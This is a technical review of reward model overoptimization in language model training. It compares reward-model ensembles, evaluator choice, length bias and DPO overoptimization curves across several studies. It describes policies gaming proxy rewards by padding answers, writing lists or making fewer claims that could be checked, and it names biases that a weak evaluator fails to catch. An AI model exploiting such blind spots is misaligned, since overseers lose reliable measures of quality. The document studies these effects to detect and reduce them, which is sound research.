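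Model 1 overrates the repetitive answer so badly that the mean ranks it above the correct one, but the other two rules do not. All three rules rank the padded list first because every model overrates it by a similar amount, which leaves no disagreement to penalize.

Worst-case optimization also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Human comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If models 1 and 3 scored every answer to this question 5 points higher, model 2 would always give the lowest score and the others would have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. The mean does not have this problem, since adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change which answer ranks highest.

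### Ensembles scored by the model that labelled their data

Coste et al. rebuilt Gao et al.'s gold-model setup with open models. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. For each of 46,000 prompts, they sampled two responses from the reference policy and used the gold model to label the better one. In a second version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

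Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. They differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

Under best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500 (8.4 nats by the formula), ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative rules, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted, showed no overoptimization, but mean optimization overoptimized with noisy labels. With clean labels, the ensembles had little overoptimization to prevent, since Coste and colleagues found it hard to observe in this range of n even for single proxies.

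The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the conservative ensembles still overoptimized, but less than single proxies did. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization in the ensembles and barely reduced their gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced gold reward considerably. With the small penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best even when training continued to 10,000 steps.

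The disagreement between ensemble members suggests why this worked. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean score, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean had probably moved toward responses that some members overrated.

The figures of 30% and 75% are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain. If we add 1 to every score, the same rise goes from 1.4 to 1.7, which is a 21% gain.

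Unlike percentage gains, win rates don't depend on where the reward scale places zero, and they make the ensembles' advantage look smaller. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model scored the ensemble's best-of-12,500 response higher than a single proxy's 57.8% of the time for mean optimization, 58.3% for worst-case optimization and 58.2% for uncertainty-weighted optimization. If scores are roughly normal, a 58% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations. The larger percentage gain may come partly from a minority of prompts on which single proxies failed badly. For the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, win rates were about 72% to 74%.

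The mean rule also matched the conservative rules on win rate, although its curve was the only one of the three to decline. Choosing between mean gold reward and win rate therefore affects how the methods rank, even with the same evaluator.

Coste and colleagues measured KL during PPO with the estimator k2, half the squared log-ratio, and ended most plots at 150. If they applied it to whole responses with roughly normal log-ratios, a value of 150 corresponds to a true KL of only about 16 nats. As they point out, the best-of-n and PPO plots therefore have different horizontal scales.

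### Ensembles trained on human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether five reward models that start from the same pretrained network differ enough to correct each other's errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They grouped these into pretraining ensembles, whose five members have different pretraining seeds, and fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members share a pretrained network, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

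The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source article. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human comparisons, while the one for news summaries was trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For XL models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two XL models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40% if they did not.

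The main evaluator was a still larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same data. Judged by T5-XXL, best-of-64 summaries chosen by XL models beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time for single models, 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 90.0% for pretraining ensembles. Both kinds of ensemble averaged their members' scores. The pretraining ensemble lost about a third less often than a single model. The order was the same on the assistant task at best-of-32, with win rates of 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

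For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty coefficient λ, with 20,000 steps per run. The average T5-XXL reward on Reddit summaries at the two weakest penalties was:

| Reward model size | λ | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble (mean) | Pretraining ensemble (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Base | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
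| Large | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Large | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| XL | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| XL | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With base models, weakening the penalty reduced the T5-XXL reward in all three columns, so even the pretraining ensemble overoptimized. With large models, only the pretraining ensemble kept improving, while with XL models all three did.

T5-XXL was trained on the same data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data, to judge which of two responses was better. They gave it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

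Ensembles also outperformed single reward models when PaLM-2 was the evaluator, but its win rates showed more overoptimization. PaLM-2 evaluated only policies trained with XL reward models. The T5-XXL scores of these policies mostly kept rising as the KL penalty was reduced to its weakest setting, while their PaLM-2 win rates fell as KL increased.

When the evaluator changed, the measure also changed, from mean reward to win rate. A mean can rise while a win rate falls if a few responses improve a lot and many get slightly worse. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared preference data. That explanation is more likely, but these results alone can't rule out the change of measure as the cause.

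### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues found the most serious problem by examining the outputs of trained policies; no automatic evaluator detected it. They looked for patterns that distinguished these outputs from those of the reference policy and from the preference data, then measured those patterns during training with large reward models.

On the assistant task, about half of the policy's responses were in list form after reinforcement learning with the pretraining ensemble, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post, although preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. News summaries became short and contained fewer specific numbers, since a summary with few claims rarely contradicts its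 source. The ensembles improved results only slightly on the news task.

Most individual members caused the same changes as the ensemble. The padded list in the toy example shows the same problem, which no rule for combining scores can fix because the members share the same mistake. Ensembles show uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the training data, every member may extrapolate the same trend, such as longer responses being better, with little disagreement.

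### Setting the two studies side by side

The setups differed in more than the evaluator:

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Gold reward model, with or without random flips | People |
| Members differ in | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning or pretraining seed |
| Largest n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning points | Checkpoints | Separate run for each penalty |
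| Evaluator | The model that supplied the labels | Larger reward model, AI judge, inspection |

The results conflict less than the papers' summaries suggest. In both studies, ensembles beat the average single model, but some ensembles overoptimized under reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was weak or absent. The best-of-n results don't conflict, because Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at about 3.2 nats and saw clear declines only in reinforcement learning, where KL was much higher.

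Studies disagree about whether an ensemble with a small KL penalty solves overoptimization. The choice of evaluator can't explain all of the disagreement, because even pretraining ensembles of base models overoptimized under T5-XXL, the nearest equivalent to the gold model of Coste and colleagues. Human labels or longer training could explain that result. The penalty coefficients also aren't comparable, because the reward scales differ.

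For the XL reward models, however, whether the same policies seemed to overoptimize depended mostly on whether T5-XXL or PaLM-2 evaluated them. An evaluator that scored lists and long summaries as highly as the ensemble did would also fail to detect the shared patterns.

Eisenstein and colleagues also objected to the use of checkpoints. A mid-training policy may have less reward than longer training would achieve at the same KL. This affects how high a method's curve is, but it can't explain why the PaLM-2 and T5-XXL evaluations of the same finished policies differed.

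### Truth defined by a reward model

A gold model that labels the proxies' training data is correct by definition. If the AlpacaFarm model overrates padded lists, padded lists count as good in that experiment, and a policy that learns to write them looks like a success.

An example from Coste and colleagues may show how the choice of evaluator changes the verdict. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single proxy named the right one but kept repeating that it was a major hub. The uncertainty-weighted policy wrote a more fluent answer but put the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. Coste and colleagues describe the conservative methods' answers as strong. The gold model probably penalizes repetition but can't check distances, and people who looked up the airport's location would rate the uncertainty-weighted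 policy's answer lower.

Randomly flipping labels doesn't make the setup much more like human feedback, because human errors often favor particular features of the text and random flips don't. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the better response in a pair still wins three times out of four, whatever its style. The flips limit how confident a proxy should be, since three-to-one odds correspond to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1. But if raters consistently give too much credit for length, every proxy trained on their labels can learn this bias, and averaging the proxies' scores won't remove it.

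The choice of gold model can also determine whether overoptimization appears. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of its labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model. The best-of-n curves for the other proxies hardly fell when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but nearly all of them fell when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped.

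Changing the gold model does not change which response a given proxy selects, so the decline came from the evaluator. In this case, the overoptimization appeared with the noisier evaluator. Like a proxy, an evaluator can fail on unusual responses, so a falling gold curve doesn't prove that the responses got worse.

### How much a shared pretrained network hides

Results from Eisenstein and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much of its error a reward model shares with others fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries of each Reddit post, then compared the scores that different reward models gave those picks. At XL size, the model that picked the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave them 2.63, and models from different pretrained networks gave them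 2.35. An unselected summary averaged 0.67.

The reward model that selected the summaries overrated them by 0.53 relative to models built on other pretrained networks. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network as the selecting model overrated them by 0.28, or 53% as much. This share was 73% at base size and 71% at large size, and it ranged from 41% to 64% on the assistant task at best-of-32. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning can't average away this shared error, however many members it has.

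The same applies to evaluators. Bai and colleagues checked their policy with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, but it shared the first model's pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that such a check may understate overoptimization. The percentages above similarly omit errors that all the T5 models share.

### Normalization and saturated win rates

Normalizing gold scores separately for each prompt can move the peak of the gold curve, because it changes how much each prompt counts in the average. Adding a constant to the whole curve or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the peak at the same KL divergence.

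Let d be the square root of KL, and suppose the gold gain is 4d − 2d² on half of the prompts and d − d²/6 on the other half. These gains peak at d = 1 and d = 3. The average of the raw scores peaks at d = 1.15, or 1.33 nats, because the first half has larger scores. If we divide that half's scores by four to put both halves on a similar scale, the peak moves to d = 1.5, or 2.25 nats. Overoptimization now seems to start at a much larger KL, even though the policies are the same.

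Wen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by dividing the gain in gold reward from optimizing a proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly with the same settings. If the proxy raises gold reward by 0.6 and direct optimization raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.4, and rescaling or shifting the gold reward doesn't change it. The two policies may still end at different KL divergences, so the ratio can't replace a reward–KL curve.

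Win rates also don't depend on scale, but they have a ceiling. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy whose average score is 1 above the baseline wins 76% of comparisons. The win rate rises to 92% at 2 above, 98.3% at 3 and 99.8% at 4. A method that is still improving can therefore seem to have stopped, and two strong methods can seem tied. By contrast, a few extreme scores can change mean reward a lot.

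### AI judges and length

An AI judge that has never seen the preference data avoids one source of shared error but may have its own biases, especially about length. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists needlessly long output among the most common ways policies exploit reward models. People also tend to prefer longer answers. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), this is why many researchers now use evaluations that correct for length.

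Showing PaLM-2 each pair in both orders removes a bias toward whichever response comes first, but not a bias toward the longer one. If PaLM-2 favors longer responses, it rated the double-length summaries too highly, and the true decline at high KL was steeper than its ratings showed.

### Checking the evaluator against correct answers

Researchers can test an evaluator on math problems because they know the correct final answers. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 public reward models on math problems, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 1,024. For each model, they fitted one curve to the gold reward and another to the proxy reward. They defined γ as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve.

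A γ of zero means the proxy curve matches the gold curve. The two curves must be on a common scale, because doubling a perfect proxy's scores would raise γ from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks responses.

Kim and colleagues calculated γ once with a reward model as gold and once with the share of correct answers, then measured how well 16 reward-model benchmark designs predicted each version. Switching from the gold model to correct answers changed a design's r² by at most 0.11 for one policy and by less than 0.01 for the other. The evaluator mattered little here, probably because Kim and colleagues had picked as gold the reward model that was best at selecting correct solutions. A team working on summaries could not choose a gold model this way, because summaries have no answer key.

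Length also mattered for the benchmarks. One design paired correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written versions, so a reward model could often distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones by style alone. This design explained at most 3% of the variation in γ, while a design with three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models explained 84% to 94%.

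Kim and colleagues nonetheless warn against designing benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible. One design had a correlation of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83.

### Win rate and bias rising together

Even an accurate judge can approve a policy that has acquired a serious fault. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from the rankings. PPO on this reward raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

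When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. The keyword still spread because it came with better writing, and a comparison doesn't record why one response won.

Hahm and colleagues then tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist exploitation. WARM averages the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same initial model. If their weights are close together, this is nearly the same as averaging their scores, because to first order each member's score differs from the averaged network's score in proportion to its displacement from the average weights, and those differences cancel. WARM therefore approximates a fine-tuning ensemble with the compute needed to run one model, but it can't show disagreement between members. InfoRM limits how much information about a response reaches the score, and RRM uses extra training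 pairs to separate relevant content from irrelevant features.

Under PPO, WARM's policy reached a win rate above 90% against the initial model, as judged by GPT-4.1, but every response contained the keyword. InfoRM's policy reached a win rate of 64% and a keyword share of up to 59%, and RRM's reached 70% and 67%. WARM would therefore rank first on a plot of win rate and last on a plot of keyword share, where lower is better. Under best-of-n, the win rate and the keyword share rose together for all three.

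Best-of-n still increased the share of responses with the keyword after a switch to reward models without the bias. This happened with each of four public reward models, even though all four preferred matched responses without the keyword. An ensemble of the four would very likely increase the share too, because the better responses in the pool were the ones with the keyword.

The experiment shows what can happen when a fault correlates with response quality, but Hahm and colleagues created that correlation deliberately. When they trained a model whose biased and unbiased responses were about equally good, best-of-n did not amplify the bias. Whether the correlation arises in ordinary training is an open question.

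### The case for averaging

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging reward models helps under certain conditions. They start by bounding the gold reward lost when a policy is tilted toward a proxy instead of the gold model. If both rewards are bounded, this loss is at most the product of the gold reward's standard deviation, the proxy's root-mean-square error, and a constant that depends on the penalty λ. The standard deviation and the error are both measured over the reference policy's responses.

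They then assume that the reward models are independent draws from some training process and that, for every response, the average over all possible draws equals the gold reward. The root-mean-square error of an average of n models therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the gold reward of the optimized policy approaches the ideal value at the same rate.

The second assumption rules out shared errors. Suppose every model has the same error b on a response, plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The mean squared error of the average is

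b² + σ²/n.

With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, the root-mean-square error is 1.12 for one model and 0.67 for an ensemble of five, and it never falls below 0.50 however large the ensemble is. The theorem applies only when b = 0.

Given fixed data and a fixed pretrained network, reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed can have independent errors. But averaging more of them doesn't remove the bias that the data and network produce, such as excess reward for lists. Varying the pretraining seed turns part of the shared error b into independent error that averaging can reduce, which is consistent with the advantage of pretraining ensembles. Errors in the human labels remain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work, and their theorem covers only the mean, so it doesn't support the conservative rules.

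### Ensemble claims that survive a change of evaluator

The best-supported claim is that an ensemble beats the average single reward model. This holds whether the evaluator is the AlpacaFarm gold model, T5-XXL or PaLM-2, although the gain is small for factual news summaries. Some single models also do well. In the best-of-n runs of Coste and colleagues, one of the five single proxies did not overoptimize. It had the highest validation loss, so the usual check of comparing validation losses would not have picked it out.

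Pretraining ensembles mostly keep their advantage over fine-tuning ensembles when the evaluator changes. When T5-XXL was the evaluator, they scored higher in best-of-n on both Reddit summaries and the assistant task. They also scored higher on the summaries under PaLM-2, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on the assistant task.

The evidence does not support the claim that conservative rules are better than a plain average. The claim rests on mean gold reward in one setup, and win rates under the same gold model show no clear difference. Under T5-XXL, the mean was usually at or near the top, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

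The claim that ensembles eliminate overoptimization depends on the evaluator. It held when the evaluator was a gold model that had labelled the training data, within a limited range of n or with a KL penalty. It failed for small reward models when the evaluator was T5-XXL, and evaluation with PaLM-2 showed declines that did not appear with T5-XXL. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and padded summaries by reading the outputs, and a flat curve under all of these evaluators would not have ruled them out.

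## Direct preference optimization: curves without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind the film-review model, trains the policy directly on pairs of responses in which people or a program have marked the better one. As KL grows, quality rises and then falls, much as it does for PPO. But DPO has no proxy reward to plot and does not cap KL, so its curves have to be interpreted differently.

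### How DPO trains on pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the tilted policy's formula solved for the reward, r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, with β in place of λ. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so log Z cancels. For a winner y₁ and a loser y₂, what remains is β times the margin

m = log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)).

The margin is positive if training has raised the winner's probability by a larger factor than the loser's. The model's predicted probability that the winner wins is 1/(1 + exp(−βm)), and DPO minimizes the average negative logarithm of this probability. Training needs no reward model and no fresh samples from the policy, so it is simpler than PPO and takes less compute.

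The coefficient β sets how large a margin the policy needs to fit a given preference. In the model with two equally likely responses, if people prefer the first 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when βm = log 9. With β = 1, the policy then gives the first response 90% of the time, at a KL of 0.37 nats. With β = 0.1, the margin has to reach 22 nats, so the policy gives the first response practically always, at a KL of 0.69 nats.

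This works only if each pair has many labels. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, whatever β is. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses this to prove that the tilted policy does not always minimize the DPO loss. With one label per pair, how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

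The loss also ignores every response outside the pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons of the first and second responses, and each response wins once. If the reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the probability, any policy that gives the first two equal probability has the lowest possible loss. These policies include the reference policy itself, at a KL divergence of 0 nats, and a policy that gives the third response 99% of the time, at 1.04 nats, although nobody rated that response. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples would be higher for the second policy, even though the DPO loss is the same for both.

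Something similar happens in language models. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the policy's probability of writing the winning responses in their training data fell over time. The loss can still improve if the probability of the losing responses falls even faster. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first rose while the probability of the winning responses fell, so the fall isn't a sign of failure in itself, but it does mean that probability is moving to responses outside the data. Researchers can only find out how much KL divergence a DPO run has reached by sampling from the policy afterwards.

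### The 2023 frontier

The original DPO paper tested the method on generating positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive review in each pair and also scored the trained models. The experiment included 22 training runs across several methods, each with its own setting for how far the policy could move, which was β for DPO and a target KL for PPO. The paper scored the policies every 100 steps and plotted all the results together as reward against KL. DPO had the highest reward across the range, and the paper concluded that DPO's tradeoff between reward and KL "strictly dominates PPO", even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

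PPO with the classifier's scores aims for the tilted policy for the true reward, which no method can beat at the same KL divergence. DPO's lead therefore shows that these PPO runs fell short of the frontier, not that DPO has a better optimum. The early PPO runs of Ziegler and colleagues also fell short on a similar sentiment task. Because the same classifier labelled the preference pairs and scored the results, the experiment could not detect any classifier errors that DPO learned.

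The plot also mixes checkpoints with runs at different β. Readers tend to take the upper edge of the points as the method's frontier, but that edge depends on how many points there are. If ten points at about the same KL have equal true reward and independent errors, the highest measured reward is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. A method with more runs or more frequent checkpoints therefore gets a higher edge even if its true reward is no better.

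*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reached the opposite ranking on Reddit summaries. It introduced P3O, an online method that learns from the difference in reward between two newly sampled responses, and reported that DPO needed 25% more KL to reach the same reward. If rewards are roughly normal, using 25% more KL efficiently would increase reward by about 12%. However, the comparison used proxy reward, which P3O optimized directly and DPO did not use. The paper also found that win rates based on proxy reward matched GPT-4's judgments only after an adjustment for KL, so equal proxy reward at different KL probably did not mean equal quality.

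### Decline within one epoch

The 2023 paper left open whether DPO overoptimizes. Rafailov and colleagues answered this with a much larger sweep on Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human-labelled pairs, using seven values of β and three losses. Besides DPO, they tested IPO, which pulls the margin toward a fixed target proportional to 1/β, and SLiC, which stops increasing it once βm reaches 1. Each run made one pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints. The vertical axis was the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

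All three losses produced hump-shaped curves. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best about a quarter of the way through the epoch, then got worse while KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL at the same settings, and their performance began to decline almost immediately. IPO ended at lower KL than the other losses for the same β, as expected from its fixed target, and showed little or no overoptimization at the largest model size.

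The timing of the peak is approximate because the checkpoints were about a quarter of an epoch apart. With 128 pairs per step, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so most of the improvement came during warmup. A lower learning rate might have moved the peak, but the sweep varied only β.

The decline itself is well supported, because it appears under quite different evaluators. GPT-4 had not labelled the training pairs in this study, but Tang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a gold model that had labelled theirs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models of 7 billion parameters and more on a general instruction dataset. DPO's win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged instruction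 benchmark, rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply.

### A good fit to a mixed set of points

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with Gao and colleagues' PPO formula. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, which they took as a sign that DPO-type methods follow the same scaling law as reinforcement learning. But they also report that a quadratic in √KL fits about as well, so the improvement came mainly from using √KL rather than from the logarithm that distinguishes the PPO formula. Because a quadratic in √KL is also Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, the data don't show whether DPO behaves more like PPO or like best-of-n.

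Sampling error makes it harder to tell which formula fits better, since a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The PPO formula also equals zero at the reference policy. Gao and colleagues had shifted their gold scores to be zero there, but a win rate is not zero there, because the reference policy wins some of its comparisons with the dataset summaries. Unless the fit includes an extra constant, it is wrong at zero KL divergence.

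Pooling β values with checkpoints raises a further problem, because two DPO policies with the same KL can differ in quality. Suppose there are two prompts of equal weight, each with a right and a wrong answer that the reference policy gives equally often. The only label for the first prompt is mistaken, while three out of four labels for the second are correct. Training each prompt's logit separately in small steps gives these results:

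| Run | KL (nats) | Right answers, first prompt | Right answers, second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, long training | 0.37 | 1.8% | 75% | 38% |
| Very small β, stopped early | 0.37 | 4.5% | 82% | 43% |

The long run has stopped changing on the second prompt but continues to fit the mistaken label on the first. A curve fitted to both points would pass between them and match neither run. The fitted formula therefore summarizes typical quality at each KL over a particular mix of settings, but doesn't predict how a single run will change as training continues.

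The scaling law of Gao and colleagues also relates its coefficients to the size of the proxy reward model, but DPO has no such model. Its nearest equivalent is the implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The average of this quantity over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, so plotting a DPO run's "proxy reward" against KL gives a straight line by definition, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Overoptimization in DPO therefore means only that gold reward falls as KL grows.

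Other training statistics are no better guides. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship, within a given model size, between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs, and the training loss was similarly uninformative. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint. A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out. To stop a DPO run at its peak, a developer needs an evaluator that judges the responses the model generates.

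### Correcting for length

DPO models tend to write increasingly long answers, so length is an obvious possible cause of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues tested a correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For each pair, the correction adds to βm a term proportional to the difference in length between the two answers. When the preferred answer is longer, this term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the policy less.

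The corrected runs followed a different curve but still declined at high KL, and Rafailov and colleagues thought the correction might make overoptimization worse. The corrected models had higher win rates when the evaluation also adjusted for length, but they did worse than standard DPO where the KL constraint was weaker. The correction thus changes which method looks better at a given KL, but length can't be the only thing DPO overoptimizes.

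The same study used regression to measure how much of the variation in implicit reward was explained by the length of each model's own responses. Length explained more for small models than for large ones, and more in runs that stayed close to the reference policy. A policy that has little capacity, or is kept close to the reference, may learn the simplest pattern in the data first. A length correction could therefore matter most at low KL, well before the decline.

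### IS-DPO and the missing samples

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute the decline to the fixed dataset. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term proportional to m². If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of this term would push the policy back toward the reference just as a KL penalty does. When the pairs come from the reference policy, the gradient matches that of a KL penalty only while the two policies are close, and it restrains the policy less as they move apart.

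Their method, IS-DPO, weights each pair by how much likelier it has become since training began:

weight = [π(y₁)π(y₂)] / [π₀(y₁)π₀(y₂)],

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. In principle, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on fresh ones. The proof assumes that the old pairs came from the reference policy. That isn't true of UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the paper, whose responses come from a pool of other models.

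The weights also slow training. If the winner's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the loser's by 4, the weight is exp(−6), or about 0.0025, and the pair has almost no further influence. Nguyen and colleagues observed the average weight shrinking during training and compare the effect to early stopping. Training settled at a √KL of about 5.5, or a KL of about 30 nats.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries for two epochs with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A gold reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results against the preferred summaries in the data. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or held steady at a much lower KL. They concluded that IS-DPO uses KL significantly more efficiently than the other methods.

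That conclusion requires a comparison at equal KL, which equal β does not provide. IS-DPO had a lower KL than standard DPO at β = 0.01 but a higher one at β = 0.1. The main plot does show win rate against √KL, with the PPO formula fitted to each method. But if its points are the policies at the end of training, as the description suggests, each curve has two coefficients fitted to points from only three values of β. At low β, the competing methods were also well past their peaks by the end of training. A DPO run that ends at a very high KL passed through 30 nats earlier in training, and its win rate at that point is the one to compare with IS-DPO's.

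The horizontal axis also has problems. Nguyen and colleagues cite Schulman's estimator k3, but their formula inverts the probability ratio. If the code followed the printed formula, the estimate would average to the KL plus another divergence that grows far faster. The inversion is probably a misprint, because their formula for the cap also has "max" where the text describes a maximum weight, which requires "min". With the correct k3, the plotted KL would be too low by at most about 1 nat out of 30, unless a rare response inflated it. The judged summaries were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with the least likely tokens excluded, so the win rates belong to a less random policy than the one in the KL formula.

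For dialogue, Nguyen and colleagues trained each method for one epoch at β = 0.05 and used several judges. RPO adds ordinary supervised training on the winners, and χPO adds a second penalty on distance:

| Method | Reward model, win rate | AI judge, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | MT-Bench, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
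| DPO with length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The first two columns show results for the same dialogue models, evaluated by a reward model and an AI judge. IS-DPO leads standard DPO by about 3 points with either. The length-corrected model ranks second according to the reward model but last according to the AI judge. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO leads IS-DPO by half a point, which is less than the standard error of a win rate on that benchmark's 805 prompts. None of these comparisons controls for KL.

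Tuning could account for some of the lead. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with seven of its relatives, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. After tuning, the other methods did no better than DPO, and some did worse. The comparison did not include IS-DPO, but Nguyen and colleagues trained every method at a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the highest of the four that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried on the same Llama model and task. A high learning rate may hurt standard DPO more than a method that slows itself down.

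Barla and colleagues handle the stopping point better by comparing methods at each one's best epoch. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses to which all of them assign high probability, much like worst-case optimization with an ensemble of reward models. On a Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the initial model, while χPO won 70.7% and DPO with a supervised term won 69.7%. These differences can't come from stopping the competitors too late, but the policies may have been at different KL divergences.

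### Online and offline training at equal KL

Tang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of online and offline training at equal KL. They used the IPO loss for both, so the only difference was where the pairs came from. The offline runs used a fixed dataset. For the online runs, they sampled new pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a proxy preference model trained on the same dataset. The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the original data and judged the results on 2,048 prompts.

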